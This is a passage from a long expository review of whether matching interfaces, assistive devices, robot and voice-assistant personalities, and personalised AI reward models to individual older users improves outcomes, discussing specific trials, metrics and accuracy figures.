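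However, SUPPLE++ built a different "ability-based" interface for each person. One person who moved quickly but inaccurately got large targets and more scrolling, while another who moved slowly but accurately got small targets in a single pane. The two might well have done badly with each other's layouts, but the experiment did not test this, since nobody used an interface built for somebody else.

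Much of the benefit may have come from changes that would suit almost anyone, and that a designer could make without testing each user's motor abilities. Time spent operating individual controls fell from 8.3 to 0.8 seconds per set of tasks, largely because the program replaced drop-down menus with lists and buttons that need a single click. The generated windows could also take up more of the screen than the ordinary ones.

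To isolate the effect of matching, researchers would have to test each person with her own layout, another participant's layout, and the one layout that works best on average. This experiment would also provide the numbers for the accuracy threshold, because g is how much better she does with her own layout than with the common one, and l is how much worse she does with the other participant's layout than with the common one. The research on memory cues came close to this design by comparing people's own cues with a stranger's.

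The experiment does give good evidence on whether to match technology to abilities or preferences. Participants with impairments saved 28% of their time with the version based on their abilities, but only 10% with the version based on their preferences. They also tended to rank the ability-based version first overall. Participants without impairments were fastest with it too, but they rated its looks 3.2 out of 7, against 5.1 for the ordinary version, and had no clear overall favourite. People's choices between two fragments of an interface were evidently a poorer guide to speed than observations of them working. Developers of AI assistants rely on similar choices when they ask raters to pick the better of two answers.

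This evidence is indirect for older adults, because the oldest participant was 56. An animated box also guided everyone to the next control, which removed most of the searching. That helped isolate movement, but an 82-year-old who has used the same menus for twenty years would also have to find things in the new layout and unlearn the old one. The movement test took the participants with impairments between 30 and 90 minutes. Based on the published averages, they saved very roughly 10 seconds per set of about ten operations, so it would take some 350 sets to make up for an hour of testing. Someone who spends hours a day at a computer would reach that number quickly, but someone who prints a letter once a month probably never would.

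### All four cells, in school exams

Educational researchers have often given students with and without an impairment both the standard and adapted versions of a test, because schools have to decide which students should get extra time or hear the questions read aloud. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes the usual standard, the *interaction hypothesis*, under which a valid adaptation raises the scores of students who need it and has little or no effect on the scores of others.

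The Council, an American advisory body, commissioned Sireci and colleagues to review 38 empirical studies. They concluded that the hypothesis was "on shaky ground". Adaptations, especially extra time, typically helped students without disabilities too. Of the 14 experiments on students with disabilities that the Council lists, six found the predicted interaction, two found it in part and six did not. Reading questions aloud is one of the better candidates for real matching. In one experiment it helped students with learning disabilities but not other students, although some other experiments found no gains or similar gains for both groups.

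If extra time raises everyone's score, an exam board that gives it only to some candidates is unfair to the rest. A product designer can welcome the same result, because she can give the slower version to everyone.

An interaction can also appear because the comparison group does worse. In a study of simplified English, the gap between native speakers and pupils still learning the language narrowed. Sireci and colleagues point out that this happened because the native speakers did worse, while the learners did not do substantially better. A researcher who reported only the gap would have called the adaptation a success.

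Another study on the Council's list is relevant to the accuracy threshold. Helwig and Tindal found that teachers could not accurately tell which pupils would benefit from having a test read to them. The teachers knew these children, so it is risky to assume that a relative or care worker can pick the right settings for an older person just because they know her well.

### Homes and computers for older people

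CAPABLE, an American programme for older people who have trouble with everyday tasks, tailors its help to each person. *Effect of a Biobehavioral Environmental Approach on Disability Among Low-Income Older Adults* (Szanton et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 300 participants in Baltimore. An occupational therapist, a nurse and a home repair worker visited each person in the CAPABLE group over five months to work on goals the person had chosen, such as getting into the bath safely. The comparison group received social visits instead. At five months, disability in basic daily activities was about 30% lower in the CAPABLE group.

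This is strong evidence that the programme works, much stronger than a survey of homes and their residents could provide, but it doesn't show that the tailoring is responsible. The comparison group got company but no repairs, nursing or therapy, and a standard package of grab bars, better lighting and exercise might have achieved much of the same result. Some tailoring is clearly necessary, since a house without steps doesn't need a ramp. It's unclear how much more benefit comes from spending weeks learning about the person, which matters because skilled visitors' time is expensive.

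PRISM, a computer system for older adults, involved far less tailoring. It offered email, web access, a calendar, photographs, games and information about local services in a simple layout. In *Improving Social Support for Older Adults Through Technology*, Czaja and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 300 people aged 65 and over, who lived alone and were at risk of isolation, to receive either PRISM or a paper binder with similar content. After six months, the PRISM group reported less loneliness, more social support and greater well-being than the binder group. After twelve months, the groups no longer differed significantly, although the PRISM group had still improved since the start.

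Everyone in the PRISM group had essentially the same system, so the trial tested good design for a group. It had no younger participants and no ordinary computer for comparison, so it can't show that the system suited older people in particular. The trial complicates the case for matching, because it shows that careful design for a whole group can do some good without individual assessment. A personalised system ought therefore to be compared with something like PRISM, not with a binder or with nothing.

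### Professional matchmakers

People often match devices to older users through conversation. The best-known framework is the Matching Person and Technology model, which the American psychologist Marcia Scherer developed for people with disabilities. It covers the user's needs and preferences, the device's functions and features, and the environment in which the person will use it, including the help available there. Questionnaires based on the model also serve as interview guides. In an interview, a therapist might learn that a man can operate a speech device but won't use it in front of his grandchildren.

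Cohen Elimelech, Rosenblum and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Older Adults’ Technology Use Preferences and Needs From a Triangular Perspective*, used Scherer's model in focus groups with 20 older Israelis, 19 family members and 20 health professionals. The relatives and professionals thought that older people's distress with technology came partly from misjudging their own abilities. If so, an interview alone will sometimes produce the wrong match, and a short practical test would help. The older participants were healthy, well educated and able to use Zoom, so people with serious impairments may see things differently.

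A Dutch project shows how matching can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the user. The city of The Hague offered older tenants free use of devices for a year and employed two consultants to do the matching. Haufe, Peek and Luijkx (2019), in *Matching gerontechnologies to independent-living seniors’ individual needs*, observed ten of these conversations and found that the project had a quota for each device. The consultants regularly suggested devices that few people had taken, even to tenants who had little need for them. One consultant said, "we give it to them, even though they might not really need it". They could also no longer offer some popular mobility aids.

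The visits also served more than one person. One caregiver wanted an electronic lock so that the family could get in quickly to check on an older woman, which met the family's need at least as much as hers. Timing also mattered. One tenant who had just moved house and had three medical appointments to attend said she wasn't up to deciding anything.

Haufe and colleagues worked with the consultants to produce a new interview guide, the Gerontechnologies Matchmaking tool. Consultants use it to ask about recent events in the person's life, her attitude to technology, her satisfaction with her present solutions and what she expects a device to do. They put the same questions to her main caregiver. The guide omits the list of every available product that consultants used to go through. The consultants tried it in nine conversations and felt that they understood people's situations better. The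 timing of the visits did not improve, because nobody had time to keep checking on the tenants.

The consultants who judged the tool had helped to design it, and Haufe and colleagues did not measure whether the tenants ended up with better devices. They suggest a randomised trial that would examine people's use of the technology and their health. Until somebody runs one, the accuracy of this kind of matching is unknown, so the threshold formula can't be applied. The tool still seems worth having, because a conversation about someone's life takes little effort and can reveal obvious mistakes, such as offering a complicated device to a woman who is moving house.

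### When failure counts as use

AI assistants leave detailed records, so researchers can be tempted to measure success by how often people use them. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2027) describe how this misled them in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*. They gave Google Home speakers, a kind that predates large language models, to 26 pairs of people for ten weeks each. Each pair was an older adult with mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline in memory or thinking that still allows mostly independent living) and a partner who helped with care. The researchers recorded 9,328 interactions and at first treated more interactions as a sign of success.

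The speakers understood only a limited set of commands, while the older adults tended to speak conversationally. For example, one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, and the speaker replied that it didn't know how to help with that. When a request failed, users often tried again, and every attempt counted as another interaction. Interviews revealed that some of the heaviest users were unhappy, because much of their use was trying to get the speaker to do one thing.

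Seven of the pairs also tried a medication reminder system for 20 weeks. About 38% of user interactions in that study came from breakdowns in the conversation. People repeated themselves, rephrased their answers or asked the speaker whether it was sure they hadn't taken their pills. They explained that their prescriptions had changed, but the system could not use the information.

Suppose two users each need 60 things from a speaker in a month. One speaker gets everything right the first time and records 60 interactions. The other user has to repeat requests so often that 38% of the interactions are repairs, so that speaker records about 97. By the usual measure, the number of interactions, the worse speaker scores over 60% higher. A designer who used this measure to compare a matched version with a standard one could easily choose the wrong version.

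Low use is just as hard to interpret. When a care partner set up the reminders, the person with memory problems could benefit without speaking to the device. In their new study, Zubatiy and colleagues are giving older people in an assisted living community a language-model assistant called Robin, which starts a conversation twice a day at times the person has chosen. When Robin announces the day's activities and a resident says nothing, the records look the same whether she got what she wanted or was in another room.

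Language models have removed the need for fixed commands, and some conversations with Robin last more than five minutes. The models have also raised expectations. A former English teacher complained that Robin discussed her book like a student who had read only a study guide. The study is at an early stage, and its participants live independently and were not recruited for cognitive impairment, so it can't yet show whether newer assistants have solved the problems of the earlier group.

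Reports from the organisations that make or distribute these devices need the same caution. ElliQ is a tabletop companion robot that starts conversations with older people who live alone. New York State's Office for the Aging, which supplies it to residents, announced in 2023 that the programme had produced a 95% reduction in loneliness and that people interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day. The office's announcement included no comparison group. Many users may well have felt less lonely, but people who accept a free robot and keep it are likely to be those who enjoy it, and the number of interactions is weak evidence of whether it helped them.

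Zubatiy and colleagues recommend giving interviews more weight than usage counts, since their participants talked about relief, companionship, trust and independence, and never about how many commands they had given. Interviews would also have exposed the repeated failures sooner. But a user can like an assistant and still miss her pills, so a trial also needs to measure the result she uses it for, such as whether she takes her medication on time, or whether the woman with the insurer's letter understands what she owes and pays before the deadline.

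Matching is easy to test with assistants, because a developer can copy one user's settings to another in seconds. Researchers could randomly assign older users their own settings, another user's settings with the private details removed, or the settings that work best across all users, and then ask everyone to deal with the same letters. A month later, they could give participants a new letter and no assistant, to see whether they had become better or worse at reading letters alone. The letters should be practice ones, since some participants would have settings that the researchers expect to be wrong for them.

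## Does matching a machine's personality to its user's help?

A designer who knows that a user has a tremor knows roughly what to build, because the keyboard should compensate for the tremor. Knowing the user's personality helps less. If the woman with the insurer's letter is shy, she might be most at ease with an assistant as reserved as she is, or she might prefer one that does most of the talking. A designer told to match the assistant to her personality still wouldn't know which to build.

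### Similarity and complementarity

Two old ideas about friendship suggest different answers. The *similarity-attraction* hypothesis holds that people like others who resemble them, and researchers have extended it to machines. The *complementarity* hypothesis holds that opposites attract. Both predict a crossover, in which introverts and extraverts do best with different machines, but they disagree about which machine suits which person, so they can't both be right for the same trait and task. Some researchers think the answer depends on the task.

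Most of this research describes personality with the *Big Five* traits, which Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. Extraverts are sociable and outgoing. Agreeable people are kind, considerate and cooperative. Conscientious people have self-control and like order and achievement. Emotionally stable people are secure and well adjusted, and open people think flexibly and tolerate new ideas. Each trait is a continuous scale, so "introvert" and "extravert" label the two ends of the extraversion scale, and many people are in between.

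Early experiments gave mixed results. In *Can Robots Manifest Personality?* (2006), Lee and colleagues gave 48 people an introverted or an extraverted version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. People enjoyed the dog more when its personality was the opposite of their own. Research on synthetic voices had favoured similarity. *Look Like Me* (Andrist, Mutlu and Tapus, 2015) cites work in which listeners, especially extraverts, felt a stronger sense of social presence when the voice's personality matched their own.

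### A coach for stroke exercises

Stroke patients have to repeat dull arm exercises for months, often with no therapist in the room. Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić (2008), in *User–robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy*, built a wheeled robot to encourage them. It talked, moved around and followed the exercises through a sensor on the arm, but never touched the patient. The extraverted version had a loud, high voice and used challenging phrases such as "Concentrate on your exercise!", while the introverted version spoke quietly in a low voice and offered gentle praise.

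The participants were healthy volunteers, not stroke patients. The 12 extraverts and 7 introverts were mostly students, aged from about 18 to 30. They used their weaker arm for four tasks of four minutes each, such as moving books to a shelf or turning the pages of a newspaper, and could say "stop" at any point. Everyone tried both versions of the robot. The table shows the average number of minutes they spent with each.

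| | Extraverted, challenging robot | Introverted, nurturing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverts | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Introverts | 6.1 | 7.4 |

This is a crossover, which most of the research on impairments lacks. It also concerns what people did, not just what they said they liked. But it isn't clear what the robot was matching. Therapy style and personality varied together, so an extravert who kept going may have responded to a personality like her own or to being challenged. Tapus and colleagues also used an older model of personality, Hans Eysenck's, which has no separate trait of agreeableness. In Big Five terms, a gentle, supportive coach is at least as agreeable as it is introverted.

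Tapus and colleagues also encouraged participants to form a social relationship with the robot based on its personality, and to act as they would with a similar person, which may well have led them to stay longer with the robot that resembled them. On the questionnaire, extraverts rated the extraverted robot's similarity to their own personality 4.9 out of 7 and the introverted robot's 3.2, which shows that they noticed the resemblance but not that they enjoyed it. The speech recognition also sometimes mistook breathing or background noise for "stop" and ended a session early. With only seven introverts, a few such errors could affect the results.

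Even if the averages are right, this group would have exercised for an average of 7.4 minutes if everyone had used the extraverted robot, and 7.9 with perfect matching. The gain is only half a minute because most of the group were extraverts, who do better with that robot anyway. An introvert gains 1.3 minutes from the gentler robot, but an extravert who gets it by mistake loses 2.9. By the accuracy formula for matching, at least 69% of the people who get the gentler robot must be introverts for matching to work better than giving everyone the extraverted one. A good questionnaire might be that accurate, but an assistant that guesses from a few typed messages might not be.

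In *Socially Assistive Robots* (2007), Tapus and Mataric describe a version that relied less on the label. Twelve healthy people moved pencils from one bin to another for 15 minutes while the robot counted. When the count fell below a threshold, the robot tried small random changes to its coaching style, distance and speed, for a minute each. It then adjusted each setting in the direction associated with the most exercises. Participants tended to prefer the matched styles and to do more or longer exercises with them.

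Adjusting to performance is attractive because the robot can correct a wrong first guess. However, the robot chose only among challenging styles for extraverts and gentle ones for introverts, so the experiment didn't test whether introverts would have moved more pencils with a challenging coach. The search for the best style could also take longer than one session, as Tapus and Mataric acknowledge, although a course of therapy would allow more time.

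### Matching a robot's gaze

Andrist and colleagues avoided the problem of therapy style by changing only where the robot looked and keeping its words the same. They first recorded four pairs of people, in which one person coached the other through a puzzle. Between puzzles, extraverts looked at their partner for about 3.9 seconds at a time and introverts for 1.6. The researchers used these patterns to program an extraverted and an introverted robot.

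Forty healthy adults aged 20 to 58 then solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs. The robot kept asking them to repeat it until they chose to stop. There were ten people in each combination of user and robot personality. Extraverts and introverts both continued significantly longer when the robot's personality matched their own.

Matching had a weaker effect on the other measures. Extraverts solved more puzzles and moved more discs with the matched robot, but introverts did not do significantly more of either. Extraverts rated the two robots' performance about equally, and introverts rated the matched robot only slightly higher. So opinion ratings alone would have given little sign that matching affected how long people worked.

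The effect of gaze is a little surprising, because the personalities were hard to tell apart. When 22 people watched videos of the robot online, they rated the extraverted version 3.8 out of 5 for extraversion and the introverted one 3.5. Perhaps introverts simply found it tiring to have a robot stare at them, and people weren't responding to its personality at all. If so, it would be more useful to know how much eye contact a user likes than where she falls on a personality scale, and easier to find out.

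The labels were fairly arbitrary too. In the study of pairs, Andrist and colleagues counted anyone who scored above 2.5 for extraversion as an extravert, but in the main experiment they split the group at 3.0. A person who scored 2.8 would have been an extravert in one and an introvert in the other. An assistant that has to choose one of two personalities has the same problem with users near the middle of the scale.

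Matching seemed to help only people who weren't very interested in the puzzle. When asked afterwards why they had carried on, 27 participants mentioned their own interest in solving it, and matching made no significant difference to them. The effect was concentrated in the other 13, or about three people per combination. That is too few to rely on, and a motivation questionnaire that participants filled in beforehand predicted nothing. The idea is plausible, though, since someone who enjoys a task needs little encouragement, and stroke exercises are rarely enjoyable.

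### Thirteen robot studies combined

Esterwood and colleagues pooled the results of 13 studies of robots, with 980 participants. The correlation between matching personalities and accepting the robot was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.43), which means that matching accounts for about 6% of the variation in acceptance. That is modest, but matching could still be worthwhile if it took little effort.

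The studies disagreed a good deal. Researchers measure such disagreement with a statistic called Q, which would be around 12 if 13 studies differed only by chance. Here Q was 42.1, so the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain was

I² = (42.1 − 12) / 42.1 ≈ 71%

The results vary so much that their average is a poor guide to whether matching will help with any one robot. Esterwood and colleagues suspect that task type, culture and gender explain some of the differences, but they had too few studies to check.

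Most outcomes concerned acceptance, such as liking the robot, enjoying it or intending to use it. In two studies, the outcome was whether people saw the robot's personality as similar to their own, which is closer to a check that the experiment worked than to a benefit. None of the studies measured whether people kept using a robot, and nearly all of them looked at extraversion. Esterwood and colleagues left out virtual agents, so their average doesn't directly cover an assistant on a phone.

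A single pooled correlation between matching and acceptance can also arise without any matching effect. Suppose 70% of participants are extraverts, everyone rates an extraverted robot 5 and an introverted robot 4, and the experimenter assigns the robots at random. Matched pairs then average 4.7 and mismatched pairs 4.3, because most of the matched pairs contain the robot that everyone prefers.

The finding on age is much weaker evidence for gerontechnology than it sounds. Matching had a significant effect in the older group but not in the younger one, and Esterwood and colleagues wrote that for designers of robots for older adults "these results clearly show the value of matching". Their older group was aged 45 to 64 and came from two studies. The estimated effect was 0.24 in that group and 0.13 in the younger one, where the interval of −0.22 to 0.52 easily includes 0.24. The data therefore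 don't show that the effect of matching depends on age, and they include no separate result for anyone aged 82.

### Voice assistants

Assistants without bodies have fewer ways to express a personality, but a voice can still convey much of it. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites research by Braun and colleagues in which people liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs.

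Snyder, Mendu and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger, preregistered test with 401 participants in *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*. Extraverts appreciated an extraverted voice, but introverts had no preference for an introverted one, so the results did not show a crossover. Participants who could not customise the assistant preferred the extraverted voice overall. On these results, a company could give everyone the extraverted voice, please the extraverts and lose nothing with the introverts.

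The assistant in this experiment gave people false information about COVID-19, which let the researchers test whether a matched voice was more persuasive. Snyder and colleagues found that matching could make people more resistant, with as many as 38% of unvaccinated participants changing their minds in favour of vaccination after hearing the misinformation. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told the New Jersey Institute of Technology's news service that the team had expected the opposite and that somebody should replicate the study before anyone applies it. That caution seems right, since there is no obvious reason why a voice like one's own would be less convincing.

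Unlike the work above, Shahid (2025) focused on older adults, in *Exploring Older Adults Perceptions of Personalities of LLM-Powered Conversational Companions*. She built a smart speaker around a large language model, and older adults tried it first in laboratory sessions and then at home, where they kept diaries. They could tell its personalities apart, and their preferences varied in both short and longer use. Someone who enjoys a bubbly companion for an hour in a laboratory may not want it at home every day, so a single trial session is a weak basis for choosing a personality.

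Shahid recommends that users personalise their companions. Varied preferences are a good reason to offer a choice, but they don't show that a person's traits predict what she will choose. If extraverts and introverts choose the chatty version over the quiet one at the same rate, a personality test won't help a designer pick between them, and the designer should ask users which they prefer.

Users' traits may also affect how they use an assistant. Shade and colleagues (2025) ran a 12-week randomised pilot in which people aged 60 and over used routines on a voice assistant. Extraversion predicted how readily participants started the routines, and agreeableness predicted how usable they found the assistant. A designer might therefore expect a less extraverted user to need more prompting, but these findings don't show that the assistant should have a personality like the user's.

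### A warm assistant or a blunt one

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested two traits on 140 older adults in *The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions*. Each participant watched 16 short illustrated scenes about Arthur, an older man living alone, whose voice assistant gave him a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. A language model wrote the explanations in one of four personalities: warm, blunt, extraverted or reserved. Thirty-five people heard each personality. Only the wording differed between them, while the facts and the synthetic voice stayed the same. When it was time to put out the rubbish, the warm assistant added, "I thought a reminder now might be helpful," while the blunt one said, "so take it out now."

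The warm assistant did better on six of the seven measures: empathy, likeability, trust, reliance, satisfaction with the explanation and willingness to adopt it. Its median empathy rating was 59 out of 100, against 38 for the blunt assistant, and its median likeability rating was 4.25 out of 5, against 3.4. The two assistants did not differ on perceived intelligence, but so many participants gave top marks for it that a small difference would have been hard to see.

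The assistant's extraversion made no overall difference on any measure. Some people found the reserved assistant "calm" and others found it "curt". Citing current sensor readings instead of past conversations raised trust in the reserved assistant by 0.31 points out of 5 but barely changed trust in the extraverted one. A reserved manner may work best when the assistant is reporting plain facts.

The result for warmth is narrower than six out of seven suggests. An earlier version of the paper compared every pair of assistants with a stricter statistical correction, and the warm and blunt assistants then differed significantly only in empathy and likeability. In that analysis, participants liked the blunt assistant less than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Participants called the blunt assistant "rude", "condescending" and "nagging". Since there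 was no neutral version, much of the apparent benefit of warmth could be the harm done by rudeness.

The earlier version reported that highly agreeable participants were especially critical of the blunt assistant, and described this as a congruence effect. The current version drops that claim and uses participants' personality traits only to check that the four groups were similar, so it does not test whether matching helps.

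Even if the earlier finding holds up, it would support matching only if disagreeable people preferred a blunt assistant. Mathur and colleagues cite an experiment by Völkel and Kaya in which agreeable users valued an agreeable chatbot most, but people marked down the disagreeable chatbot however agreeable they were themselves. This counts against the similarity hypothesis, which implies that disagreeable people should enjoy a disagreeable machine.

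### Liking a machine and doing better with it

People can do more for a machine without liking it more. Tapus and colleagues cite a study by Goetz and Kiesler in which people enjoyed a humorous robot but complied more with a serious one. Andrist and colleagues found that extraverts worked longer with a robot matched to their personality but didn't rate it more highly.

There is some evidence that people like a machine more when its personality resembles their own, but mainly for extraversion and more consistently among extraverts than introverts. The robot dog is a clear exception. The best evidence that matching improves performance is the crossover in the two coaching experiments, which involved 59 healthy people and mostly measured how long they persisted in one sitting. Nobody has shown that a matched coach helps a stroke patient regain the use of an arm, and more minutes of exercise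 wouldn't guarantee recovery. The long-term benefit is unknown. A personality that is pleasant in the first week may become irritating by the tenth, or the user may stop noticing it.

For older adults, ordinary courtesy probably helps more than matching personalities. Mathur and colleagues found a sizeable difference between a warm and a blunt assistant across the whole group, without sorting anyone by personality, whereas no study reviewed here shows that people over 65 do better with a machine that shares their traits. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has tested warmth for everyone against a matched personality in the same experiment. A warmer assistant may also be less accurate, which would limit warmth as a general solution.

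Matching a user's mood may work better than matching her personality. In driving research that Andrist and colleagues describe, drivers had fewer accidents and paid more attention to the road when the car's voice matched their mood, energetic for happy drivers and subdued for upset ones. But moods change, so a system has to keep detecting them correctly, and a cheerful voice at the wrong moment could be worse than a neutral one.

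So a designer has little reason to give the woman with the letter a personality test. The designer would do better to start with a polite, clear assistant and let her make it brisker or chattier whenever she likes. If she is sociable with her neighbours but asks for her insurance to be explained in two sentences, her request is better evidence of how the assistant should answer than her extraversion score.

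## How is an AI assistant fitted to one user?

Suppose the woman with the insurer's letter wants her post explained in two sentences. She could write that as an instruction, or the assistant's software could keep a note of it. The developer could also train the model on her choices between answers, or adjust the numbers inside the model while it runs. These methods differ in what they can change and how much somebody has to know about her.

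### Written instructions

A written instruction can change tone, length, vocabulary and format, or set rules such as "always give the payment deadline first". It takes effect immediately and needs no data about the user beyond what the instruction contains. It is also the main method available to people outside the AI companies, who usually access a model over the internet and can't alter it. In a review cited in *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), 130 of 153 papers on language models at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used closed models from OpenAI's GPT family.

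Rahman and Desai's method, Trait Modulation Keys, builds a personality from two kinds of instruction. For each Big Five trait, a *personality key* describes a disposition in adjectives, and a *style cues key* gives rules for wording. For a highly agreeable assistant, the personality key describes it as kind, considerate and warm, and the style cues key specifies polite phrases and softened suggestions. Each trait can be set to low, medium or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

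To check the settings, Rahman and Desai had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fill in personality questionnaires under all 243 combinations of settings. On a 20-item questionnaire, 1,122 of the 1,215 trait scores (five for each combination) fell in the intended range, a match rate of 92.3%. All 93 misses occurred at the medium setting, where the match rate was 77% of 405 scores, compared with 100% at the two extremes. No score missed its range by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Still, control may matter most at the medium setting, because earlier research by Völkel and Kaya, which Rahman and Desai cite, recommended moderate chatbot personalities over extreme ones.

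A questionnaire is also a weak test of how an assistant behaves. A model instructed to be talkative will agree that it talks a lot. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between language models' answers about their own personality and their behaviour. A better test is whether people notice the intended trait in ordinary answers. Mathur and colleagues added a separate check of this kind in their study of older adults, where they used these keys to write the warm, blunt, extraverted and reserved explanations.

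One personality may not suit the same user all day. *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents* (2026) proposes software that makes an assistant concise and serious for an urgent medical reminder, and more encouraging when the user is trying to change a habit over months. That seems sensible. The paper also proposes making the assistant less extraverted for introverted users, but there is much less evidence for that change.

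Users can also adjust the assistant's personality themselves, as they did during conversations in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026). Several still found the agent rude, rigid or unpleasant at times, although they had full control of its settings. Users can't easily predict how a "less agreeable" assistant will sound until it replies. A request about the answer itself, such as "two sentences, please", is easier to get right.

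### Stored memory and user profiles

Memory saves the user from repeating herself, and it can change what the assistant says as well as how it says it. It requires a history of interactions with the user and a way to turn that history into accurate notes.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides personalization into three steps and tests each on 550 real conversations from 50 people. A model first lists lasting facts and preferences from a person's old conversations. It then selects those relevant to a new request, and finally writes an answer that uses them.

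Most earlier tests had used artificial conversations, which proved easier. With real conversations, annotators judged an additional 22% of the extracted notes to be faulty. Over half of the faulty notes were overgeneralisations, such as the claim that someone "is learning French" after a single translation request. Another 16% mistook details of the task for facts about the user. For example, one note credited a user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter. An assistant could similarly record that an older woman has dementia because she asked about her neighbour's dementia medicine.

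An assistant can also make mistakes when it fails to identify who is talking. The researchers identified users by a scrambled version of their internet address, so a couple sharing a connection would count as one person. A smart speaker in a shared kitchen has much the same problem.

The later steps also had errors. Models marked 20% to 40% more notes as relevant than people did. In 54.6% of cases, people judged the personalised answer no better than a generic one, although language models acting as judges widely rated it better. A developer who relies on automated judges would therefore overestimate the benefit. The human judgements are also imperfect, because the people who checked the notes were hired annotators rather than the users themselves, and their agreement with one another was modest (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

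Many of the faulty notes could be fixed. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model on the annotators' judgements to flag unsupported notes, and the original model then revised the flagged notes. In a trial with 250 notes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### Reward models that depend on the user

Some preferences are hard to put into an instruction. A user may reliably prefer one explanation of her bill to another without being able to say why. Training on her choices can capture such a preference, and can also change tendencies across all of the assistant's answers. This training needs a reward model that accounts for who is choosing.

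The standard formula for preference training, known as the Bradley-Terry model, has room for the user. If x is the request, a and b are two answers and u is the user, the chance that u prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The ordinary, pooled version leaves out u.

Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer short answers, 30 prefer long ones, and each picks the preferred kind nine times in ten. Short answers then win 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. The pooled model fits this with a score gap of ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.66 in favour of short answers. A model that includes u would fit a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, in favour of short answers for the 70 users and long answers for the 30. It would predict 90% of choices correctly, compared with at most 66% for the pooled model.

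The pooled model also hides the disagreement. Its data look exactly like those from 100 people who all mildly prefer short answers, so a developer who sees only the scores has no reason to suspect that 30 users strongly want something else.

Training then makes the majority's advantage bigger. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training multiplies the starting odds of a short answer over a long one by

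e^(gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take an assistant that starts by giving short and long answers equally often, and let β be 0.25. After training, it gives short answers about 93% of the time, and it does so for everyone. Two-thirds of the votes have become nearly all of the answers.

### Learning about a user from a few choices

Including u is hard in practice because a new user has no record and few people would sit through thousands of comparisons. In principle, a few comparisons may be enough. In the example above, a new user is 70% likely to belong to the group that prefers short answers. That probability falls to 21% if she picks a long answer once and to 3% if she does so twice.

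Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built an early method on this idea. They replaced u with a *latent variable*, z, a list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes and that the system has to infer. A network called an encoder estimates z from a few of her past choices, and the reward model uses z when it scores answers. The developer trains the two together to maximise the average of

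log σ(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z)) − λ × KL(q, p)

where a is the answer she chose and b the one she rejected. The first part is larger when the model predicts her choices well. In the second part, q is the encoder's estimate of z, which is a spread of likely values, and p is a standard spread that is the same for everyone. KL measures how far q is from p, and λ sets how much that distance costs. This discourages the encoder from drawing a very precise portrait of someone from a handful of clicks. Nobody has to enter her age or diagnosis.

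Poddar and colleagues tested the method on artificial users, some of whom always judged answers by helpfulness and others by honesty. They kept only the pairs of answers on which the two types disagreed. Pooled models were correct about 50% of the time, the same as chance, and the method with z was correct about 75% of the time. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many, which would help an older user who tires easily.

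The method can also fail without anyone noticing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model may learn to ignore z, partly because it can already predict many choices from the text of the request and answers. On data with four types of artificial user, variational preference learning predicted 57.1% of choices and a pooled model 57.4%, so the assistant would not really have been personalised.

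Their remedy is to invent an opposite for each user by reversing all her choices, and to train the encoder to place the two on opposite sides of zero. An encoder that ignored her choices would put both in the same place. The remedy raised accuracy to 62.2%. Developers could run a similar check on any personalised system by swapping two users' values of z and seeing whether the scores change.

### How accurate the newest methods are

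The reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a description of what the user seems to want from a particular request, turns it into weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. It can repeat this 16 times for the same user, add eight sets of scores based on people with similar tastes, and combine all the scores.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred. The choices come from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and PRISM, a research dataset that also records facts about its participants. Every method uses the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would score 50%.

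| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Model with the user's past choices in its instructions | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with combined scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Variational preference learning did clearly worse here than a pooled model that ignored who the user was. Real people's choices are evidently much messier than those of artificial users who each follow one fixed principle. P-GenRM at its best beat the pooled model by 8.7 and 4.8 points on the two collections. It reasons in words before scoring, which the pooled model doesn't do, so some of that gain may come from the reasoning rather than from knowing the user. Even the best method got about a quarter of the choices wrong in one collection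 and about a third in the other.

These results support the gerontologists' doubts about age as a guide. On PRISM, adding demographic facts to a model's instructions improved accuracy by less than one point, while adding the person's past choices improved it by three to four. P-GenRM was also well below its accuracy with the user's own history when it used only the eight sets of scores based on similar people, reaching 66.9% and 57.7%.

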